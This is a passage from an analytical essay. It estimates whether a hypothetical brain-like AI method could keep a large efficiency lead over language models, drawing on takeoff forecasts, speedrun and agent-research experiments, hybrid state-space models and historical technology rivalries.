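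Tuning a small model doesn't guarantee gains on a large one. Gundlach found similar but slightly smaller gains on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the speedrun's founder has said that some of the changes probably won't scale. Others have scaled well, including Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun and later used to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2. In a parallel contest with a 350-million-parameter model, most of the progress came in one step, when somebody applied the changes that had worked on the smaller model. A challenger could likewise save compute by doing much of its tuning on small models, as long as they behave like its large ones.

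### Byrnes's case for a short wait

Byrnes expects a much faster transition than in any of the histories above. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once a brain-like system does anything impressive that resembles general intelligence, turning it into a superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years of elapsed time. At the low end, a single training run could reach both stages in the same week. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, developers and their AI systems do millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap.

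His main reason is that he thinks human intelligence has a fairly simple core, since the brain's design has to fit in a small genome. The same brain design has also been enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Once researchers understood that core, they could take any missing details from the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already written.

Byrnes's second reason is that the system would have to work everything out for itself instead of imitating people, so reaching human level would be the hard part. After that, its developers could make it larger and faster, or run many copies that share what they learn.

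Byrnes also expects experiments to be quick. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the long series of improvements to language models depended largely on their need for data and computing power. A brain-like method wouldn't need a big collection of human text, and its training runs would be small. If a full run takes 2 × 10²² operations, as he guesses, 100 runs would take 2 × 10²⁴, a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Developers could tune hyperparameters at full size and would hardly need scaling rules or code for thousands of chips.

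This part of the argument rests on the premise that the method has a large lead, and it seems right if that premise is true. Experiments are fast only if the method needs very little compute, so a challenger with a small lead would have slower experiments and probably take longer to mature. L and T depend on each other, so a forecaster who lowers one should usually change the other too.

Greenblatt objects that an early version might need a thousand times as much compute as the finished one, and that reducing this would take years of ordinary research. Greenblatt estimates that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human. On Byrnes's numbers, 300 times more compute is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what GPT-4's training used. If the early version is a thousand times less efficient, the figure rises to 6 × 10²⁷,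 more than four times the estimate for a leading language model of 2026. The supply of chips could then slow progress, as it does for language models.

Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on around 20 innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation was probably useful by itself, and an AI with only some of them might be very expensive or about as able as an unskilled person. A different reader replied that engineers developed the steam engine from simpler machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

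Byrnes replies that a system without the essential parts wouldn't do anything impressive, so the two years in his estimate wouldn't have started. This makes his estimate easier to defend but less useful for calculating T, because it leaves out any work done before the impressive demonstration.

The speedrun gives him some support, since a 33-fold improvement took less than one person-year and he allows up to 30. But the people who achieved it were improving a method that thousands of others had studied, and most of their gains came from copying existing ideas. METR estimates that an original change took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as a copied one.

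### The years before a method looks relevant

Byrnes agrees that most of the work comes before his two years begin. Language models make this earlier stage harder, because they can already do so much that a new method won't attract much attention or money until it can do something they can't. He thinks brain-like methods will probably be in a position like that of probabilistic programming today, a field that most people ignore even though it has keen supporters and a few commercial uses.

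He thinks the easy efficiency gains would also come during this stage, since nobody would wait a year for a training run that a few months of engineering could shorten. That would explain why so little work remained afterwards. But the years spent on this stage count towards T, and language models keep improving during that time.

If a small group works on the core idea for four years before anyone else notices, and the method then matures in two, T is six years. With language models improving threefold a year, a 1,000-fold lead would shrink to 1.4-fold in that time. Counting only the last two years would give 111-fold. There is no obvious reason for the early stage to be short, since few people would be working on the method then.

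Nobody may find the core idea for some time either. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that the new paradigm would arrive in 5 to 25 years. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gets a somewhat similar answer from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In its usual form,

chance of no successor within t years = age ÷ (age + t)

Transformers are nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, the essay gives a 25% chance within five years and a middle estimate of 16 years. The only fact about AI that the rule behind these estimates uses is a starting date, so it can only be a rough guide.

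This wait doesn't count towards T, but it shrinks the lead Byrnes measures against the language models of 2022. If language models improve threefold a year, that lead would be gone by early 2029, before the earliest arrival date in his range.

### Whether AI agents shorten the wait

AI agents can already write useful kernels. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel for the Gemini models by 23% in 2025. This cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because training involves a lot of other work.

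Agents also share credit with people for four of the 77 speedrun records. For three of these, agents wrote a combined kernel for calculating the loss, improved how kernels use memory, and improved training across several chips. For the fourth, an agent found that the software had been ignoring one of the model's settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR judged none of the four to be a deep idea, but most of the recent human records weren't deep either.

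Two years ago it wasn't clear whether agents could contribute at all. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from 2025, tested only whether they could reproduce 19 known records, with or without hints. In 2026, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for chips and model use to try to improve on a recent record by themselves. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. People would have achieved the same for roughly $2,500 to $3,750 of labour. The speedrun's maintainer thought some of the agents' ideas were good but that the agents were mostly adjusting settings. The maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the speed-up.

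Agents did better on another track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes an experiment in May in which two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The better agent cut the number of steps to 2,930, compared with a human best of 2,990.

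By August the human record was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger test in which 18 models, without internet access, started from a version that needed 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. However, none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the ingredients that worked resembled published ideas. On a separate benchmark, agents given less than three days recovered under 10% of what people had achieved in five months.

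Any effect of AI on the overall pace of progress is hard to see. METR found no clear acceleration up to August 2026 in public records of progress on seven optimization problems, including the speedrun, chess engines and data compression. But AI companies may be keeping their best results secret, and newer models may do better. On a later visit to Anthropic, METR did find faster progress, which it attributed mostly to AI.

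If agents help both sides equally, the surviving lead doesn't change. In the worked case, a thousandfold lead falls to 12-fold over four years. If agents make all research twice as fast, the challenger needs only two years to mature, but language models improve ninefold a year. They still improve 81-fold in that time, so the lead again falls to 12-fold. The next table shows how the outcome changes at the same ninefold rate if agents help one side more than the other.

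| Challenger's research speed | Maturation time | Surviving lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 years | 0.15 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 2.7 years | 2.9 |
| Twice as fast | 2 years | 12 |
| 3 times as fast | 1.3 years | 53 |

Language models have two advantages over a new method. AI agents have learned from an enormous amount of code and writing about transformers, and so far they have mostly recombined existing work. They would have much less to work with when developing a new method. Leading AI companies can also use their own strongest models without the limits they place on customers. Anthropic, for example, restricted Claude Fable 5's help with building pretraining pipelines and distributed training systems for frontier language models, and developers of a new method might face the same restrictions when they asked for similar software.

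Other things favour the new method. Agents work best when they can test an idea quickly and get a clear score, and Byrnes's small training runs would let them do that. Writing a fast kernel for an unfamiliar operation also relies on general knowledge of chips, which agents already have. In METR's simple model of agent research, agents find a limited set of easy improvements and then fall behind people. If that's right, a method that no agent has worked on yet still has all of its easy improvements left, while agents have already found many of those for language models.

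Byrnes expects language models to be a useful tool for finding the new method, much like a good programming library, but not to discover it themselves. The experiments of 2026 fit that view so far, though they tested improvements to an existing method, not the search for a new one. Agents probably help work on language models more than work on the new method until the new method has a working program and a score to improve. After that, the new method could gain more from agents, if its training runs really are small.

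## How an established method responds to a challenger

The formula for the surviving lead treats the two methods as improving separately. But language-model developers can copy parts of a challenger, which cuts its lead at once. The challenger's developers can also use much of what others have built for language models, which makes the lead shrink more slowly. Both have already happened with state-space models, probably the transformer's most successful rival so far.

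### How transformers absorbed a rival

State-space layers and the closely related linear-attention layers replace attention's growing record of the text with a fixed-size summary, which can't hold every detail. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tiny model relying on such a summary got 99.4% of exact lookups wrong, but made no errors with one attention layer added.

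Hybrid models combine Mamba layers with attention layers. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained several 8-billion-parameter models at NVIDIA on the same text with the same settings. After 1.1 trillion tokens, a pure Mamba-2 model scored 29% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the transformer scored 46%. More training nearly closed that gap, but the pure model still did badly at tasks like finding a number in a long phone book. A hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. The researchers predicted it would also generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer.

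Test scores don't convert easily into a factor for the formula. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, measured training efficiency more directly. They replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with Gated DeltaNet, a recent kind of linear attention. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35% less training compute and the same MMLU score with 49% less, gains of about 1.5-fold and 2-fold. The replaced layers could attend to only the previous 4,096 tokens, so the gain over a transformer with full attention in every layer might differ.

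Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models and fitted a scaling law with a separate term for data, B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. With β set to 0.22 for both designs, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. To shrink its data term to the hybrid's level, the transformer needs

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as many tokens. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two designs' exponents, so there is little sign that the gain keeps growing with scale, as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did. They do project that the saving in tokens rises from 1.3-fold for a model with a billion parameters to 1.9-fold for one with 70 billion, but the largest model in the fit had only about a billion. At 10²² operations, the confidence interval for the hybrid's advantage in loss includes zero.

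Hybrids also did better in other controlled comparisons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Kimi Linear* that a hybrid beat full attention on every task they tried when both were trained with the same recipe. The hybrid also needed up to 75% less memory for earlier tokens, as expected if only one layer in four keeps a growing record. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports an average of 53.8% on nine benchmarks for a hybrid and 49.9% for full attention. Developers are also still improving the new layers. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), replacing Gated DeltaNet with the linear attention from Kimi Linear lowered the loss by about 0.02. If the loss was near 2 and the exponent b was 0.05, the same reduction would otherwise take about 1.2 times the compute.

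Developers report much larger gains for finished models, but these combine many changes. According to Alibaba Cloud, the hybrid Qwen3-Next outperforms the older Qwen3-32B and took less than 10% of the GPU hours to train. But Qwen3-Next uses 3 billion parameters per token and the older model uses 32 billion, so its mixture-of-experts design alone could explain most of the saving. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next roughly matches a larger predecessor that took nine times as many operations to train. Both models are hybrids, so none of that gain came from switching to the hybrid design. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) notes that Qwen models had used it since Qwen3.5, the predecessor's generation. Kimi (2026) reports a roughly 2.5-fold improvement from its K2 model to the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3, a hybrid released about a year later, but that figure covers all changes together, including better data.

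*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains why the Chinese company MiniMax built a hybrid and then went back to full attention. The hybrid had matched full attention on standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. When MiniMax tried layers that attend only to recent text, MMLU scores hardly changed, but the score for identifying the most common words in a very long text fell from 90 to 72. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that none of the hybrids it tested could reliably answer questions that required combining two facts. A new method can therefore lead on easy tests and still have a weakness that appears only on harder tasks or in larger models.

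For the incumbent, a gain of 1.5- to 2-fold equals five to seven months of progress at threefold a year. Absorption did much more damage to state-space models as a separate challenger, because they now have to beat a hybrid that has most of their advantage over the transformer and fewer of their weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) shows a similar effect between companies. This hybrid generates text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, but only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid. The models differ in other ways, so the hybrid design may not explain the whole difference.

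A company can sometimes adopt part of a rival method without training a new model, which preserves most of what it spent training the original. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes converting a finished transformer into a hybrid by replacing three-quarters of its attention layers and training it further. At a text length of 128,000 tokens, the converted model needs about a quarter as much memory for earlier text as the original.

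### What language models could take from a brain-like method

State-space layers were easy to add to language models because they can take the place of attention layers. Both kinds of layer take in a list of numbers for every token and output a list of the same size, and backpropagation can train either kind along with the rest of the network. An idea from neuroscience that meets the same conditions could enter language models just as quickly, at least if its inventors publish it. Such ideas might include better short-term memory, sparser activity, or new patterns of connection between layers.

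Gated DeltaNet already contains a small learning rule of this kind. It stores pairs of keys and values, and when a familiar key comes up, it compares the stored value with the new one and writes in part of the difference:

new value stored = old value + β × (observed value − old value)

If the old value is 5, the observed value is 8 and β is 0.5, the layer stores 6.5. A separate setting makes old contents fade. The layer therefore learns from a local error while the model is in use, which is one of the things people admire in brains. But this learning changes only the summary of the current text. The model's parameters don't change, and the next conversation starts with an empty summary.

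Lasting learning would be harder to add to language models, and readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about whether companies could do it. One thought the obstacle was mostly economic, since companies release new models every few months and a customer's specially trained copy would need training again after each upgrade. Another said that an agent that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person might need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task, which no employer would put up with. Byrnes believes that nobody can turn a language model into a real continual learner by changing its later training. If he's right, companies can't add this part of the brain's method to language models.

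A replacement for backpropagation wouldn't fit into the established method either, nor would a system that learns everything from its own exploration. Developers could still connect such a system to a language model, as Greenblatt expects, but they would be running two methods side by side.

How much language-model developers gain by copying some of a challenger's ideas depends on whether those ideas work separately. Suppose a thousandfold lead comes from three separate ideas worth tenfold each. If developers copy one, the lead immediately drops to a hundredfold, the same loss as 2.1 years of language models improving threefold a year. If the three ideas work only in combination, developers gain nothing by copying one. Byrnes's picture of a simple core that does nothing impressive until it is complete is closer to the second case.

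### How late a new paradigm might branch off

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander treats the history of AI as an evolutionary tree and asks how recent the last common ancestor of language models and the first AGI will be. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010 and the transformer from 2017. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, also expects AGI to come from deep learning, though not from language models. On this view, most of what the field has built would carry over to a "new paradigm".

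Alexander concludes that a more efficient brain-like learning method would mature quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and companies now have the chips. He also expects them to ignore new paradigms while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, and the one that worked would resume progress from where language models had stopped, at about the same rate.

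The claim about scaling up fits the transformer's history fairly well, but it fits state-space models badly, because their developers spent most of two and a half years improving the idea itself. "A few months" also assumes that somebody has already done this work on the winning proposal, which seems unlikely if companies ignore new paradigms until they need one. But companies adopted hybrids while ordinary transformers were still improving, which suggests that they don't ignore all new paradigms. They may be much more willing to bet on a method that shares a lot with what they already have, as hybrids do, than on one that shares little.

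If Alexander is right, the efficiency lead matters less than the argument about shrinking leads assumes. A company whose language model had stalled would switch to a method that was only slightly better, as long as the new method could keep improving. By then, language models would be improving by a factor close to 1 each year, which is almost no improvement, so even a small lead would last.

### What a challenger inherits

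State-space models also show how much a new method can borrow from an established one. Waleffe and colleagues reused the transformer's hyperparameters for Mamba and built the new layers into NVIDIA's existing training software, so they could immediately split hybrid models across many chips. Splitting was less efficient for the first Mamba, which needed two rounds of communication between chips per layer, compared with one for a transformer. Mamba-2's design reduced that to one.

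Low-precision number formats need similar care. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens with most of its arithmetic in a 4-bit format, and its loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than with 16-bit numbers. But *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that in a smaller model of the family, the format rounded as many as 40% of the values in some Mamba layers to zero. NVIDIA kept those layers and several others at higher precision.

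Software for running a finished model carries over less easily. Many requests begin with the same text, and prefix caching stores the work done on that text for reuse. The standard version assumes a separate record for each token, which a model that keeps a running summary doesn't have. MiniMax listed the lack of prefix caching among its reasons for staying with full attention, and Kimi had to write a new version for K3. An early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimizing kernels, so developers of a new method can use existing language models to write at least some of the software they lack.

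A brain-like method would inherit less than state-space models did. The table gives a rough sorting.

| Gain made for language models | Use to a brain-like challenger |
|---|---|
| Faster chips and low-precision arithmetic | Mostly usable, after adaptation |
| Code for training across many chips | Partly usable, but less necessary if training runs are small |
| Optimizers such as Muon | Usable only if the method learns from gradients, as backpropagation does |
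| Attention kernels and distillation from language models | Probably little or none |
| Curated text | Unnecessary if the method learns from experience |

By not learning from text, the challenger would miss the chance to train on an existing language model's outputs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two hybrid models with state-space layers, each of which NVIDIA trained for a trillion tokens on the outputs of the next larger Nemotron 3 model. State-space layers could benefit from this training because they also predict text.

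Byrnes calls data improvements basically moot for the method he expects, and its developers would save the money that others spend on expert-written text. But the incumbent's gains from better text still count towards g.

Gains that the challenger inherits raise h, its yearly improvement in the formula. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that fitting software to chips cut costs 2.5-fold over seven years, or 1.14-fold a year. Suppose a challenger inherits this and a few general training tricks, for a total of 1.2-fold a year, while the cost of training a language model falls threefold a year. After four years, a thousandfold lead in cost would shrink to 1,000 × (1.2/3)⁴, or about 26-fold, roughly double the 12-fold lead that would remain without the inherited gains.

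A challenger that learns from text by backpropagation can use nearly everything made for transformers, but the same similarity lets transformer developers copy its best parts. Byrnes's brain-like system would get little help from work on language models and lose little to copying, so the simple formula with h near 1 may describe it better than it describes a close relative of the transformer.

### The sailing ship effect

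The sailing ship effect is the idea that an established technology improves faster because a new one threatens it. W. H. Ward named the effect in 1967, claiming that sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after steamships appeared than in the three hundred years before.

Later researchers doubt that competition from steam caused the improvement in sailing ships. John Howells argued in 2002 that sailing-ship builders were responding to other pressures, including competition from one another, and that there are few convincing examples of an established technology improving because of a challenger. Sandro Mendonça concluded in 2013 that much of the improvement came before steamships were serious competitors on the same routes.

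Only the extra improvement that a challenger prompts reduces its lead further, because g already includes what the incumbent would have achieved anyway. If a challenger's arrival raised g from 3 to 4, a thousandfold lead would shrink to about fourfold after four years, instead of about twelvefold. But language-model companies already compete fiercely with each other, so a new method might not add much pressure. It might affect them more by giving them ideas to copy.

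### Three challengers that lost ground

Optical lithography is the best-known case of an old technology outlasting predictions of its limits. It prints circuits on chips by projecting light through a lens, and the smallest feature it can print is roughly

k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the rest of the process. A leading machine of 1978 used light of 436 nanometres and an aperture of 0.28. With k at about 0.8, it could print features of about 1,250 nanometres. Experts of the time expected the technology to stop working at around 1,000, and companies spent heavily on X-ray and electron-beam alternatives.

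In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995), Rebecca Henderson argued that these forecasts had treated as fixed several things that engineers could change. Lenses, light-sensitive coatings and chipmakers' control of their processes all improved more than expected. The most advanced machines of this type eventually used light of 193 nanometres, an aperture of 1.35 and a k of about 0.27, which gives a resolution of 39 nanometres. The 32-fold improvement came from a factor of 2.3 in wavelength, 4.8 in aperture and 3 in k. A successor using extreme ultraviolet light entered mass production only around 2019, more than thirty years after the first experiments. The experts had greatly underestimated G, the improvement still available to the incumbent.

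Bubble memory competed with two established technologies that kept improving, disks and memory chips. It stored data as tiny magnetic regions in a thin film, kept its contents without power and had no moving parts. Texas Instruments sold a chip holding 92,000 bits in 1977, and Intel had one holding a million bits two years later. Manufacturers hoped bubble memory would fill the gap between slow, cheap disks and fast, expensive memory chips, but both became much cheaper. Memory chips fell from roughly $6,500 a megabyte in 1980 to about $300 five years later, according to advertised prices that John McCallum collected. Small hard disks cost about $300 a megabyte in 1980 and a small fraction of that by the end of the decade. Texas Instruments gave up on bubble memory in 1981, but it survived for a while in military and industrial equipment, where resistance to shock and dust was worth the price.

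Thin-film solar panels had a measurable lead in cost. In 2008, crystalline silicon panels sold for about $4 a watt, partly because purified silicon was scarce. At the end of that year, First Solar was making thin-film panels for $0.98 a watt. Then new silicon factories opened and Chinese manufacturers expanded. By the end of 2011, the price of silicon panels had fallen 1.6-fold a year, to about $1 a watt, while First Solar's cost had fallen only 1.1-fold a year, to about $0.73. The ratio shrank from 4 to 1.4, and both figures overstate thin film's lead because they compare silicon's selling price with First Solar's manufacturing cost. Thin-film panels also produced less power for their area, so they cost more to install. Solyndra, a thin-film company with a $535 million federal loan guarantee, went bankrupt in 2011. First Solar survived, but thin film's share of the world market fell from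 about a sixth in 2009 to about a twentieth a decade later.

### Challengers that won, and what larger studies found

Electric lighting beat gas lighting even though gas lamps were improving quickly. Several years after Edison's bulb of 1879, Carl Auer von Welsbach invented a mantle that glowed in the flame and gave roughly five times as much light from the same gas, which kept gas competitive for years. But electric lamps improved too, from about 3 lumens per watt with carbon filaments to about 10 with tungsten in the early twentieth century. They also had no flame or fumes, and the same wires could run motors, advantages that gas lamps couldn't match by getting cheaper.

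Steamships replaced sailing ships one route at a time. C. Knick Harley showed in 1971 that steam took over short routes first, because early engines burned so much coal that ships on long voyages had little room left for cargo. As engines became more efficient, steam spread to longer routes, but sailing ships remained in use on the longest ones for decades. A brain-like system might likewise take over some kinds of work early while language models remained in use for others.

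These cases are all famous because something dramatic happened, so they don't tell us how often challengers win. In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied the question more systematically, using performance records for 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump, and the performance curves of rival technologies could cross several times or never. In a 2011 study of 36 technologies, they found that rivals often coexisted for a long time. These results are a reason not to rely too heavily on a constant g, since a challenger that has lost its lead might regain it with one good idea.

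Ron Adner and Daniel Snow described another response in 2010. A new technology can reveal that some customers have needs the old one serves better. The old technology's makers can then retreat to those customers instead of competing for the whole market, as makers of mechanical watches did after quartz watches arrived. Asking whether a brain-like method could keep its lead assumes that it and language models compete on the same tasks, but the answer may vary from task to task.

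These histories show that people often compare a new technology's future with an old one's present, and that they can badly misjudge how much the old one can still improve. They are weaker evidence about learning algorithms, and they give no reason to expect any particular value of L or g. Silicon panels and memory chips got cheaper partly because companies built bigger factories, which took years. A rival lab can copy a published algorithm in days, so absorption should be faster in AI than it was in manufacturing.

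The lead claimed for brain-like methods is also far larger than any in these cases. Against an incumbent improving 1.6-fold a year, thin film's fourfold lead would last three years, but a thousandfold lead would last almost fifteen. Language models improve much faster than silicon panels did, which offsets part of the advantage of a larger lead. Unlike solar panels, a capable brain-like system could also do research on improving its own design.
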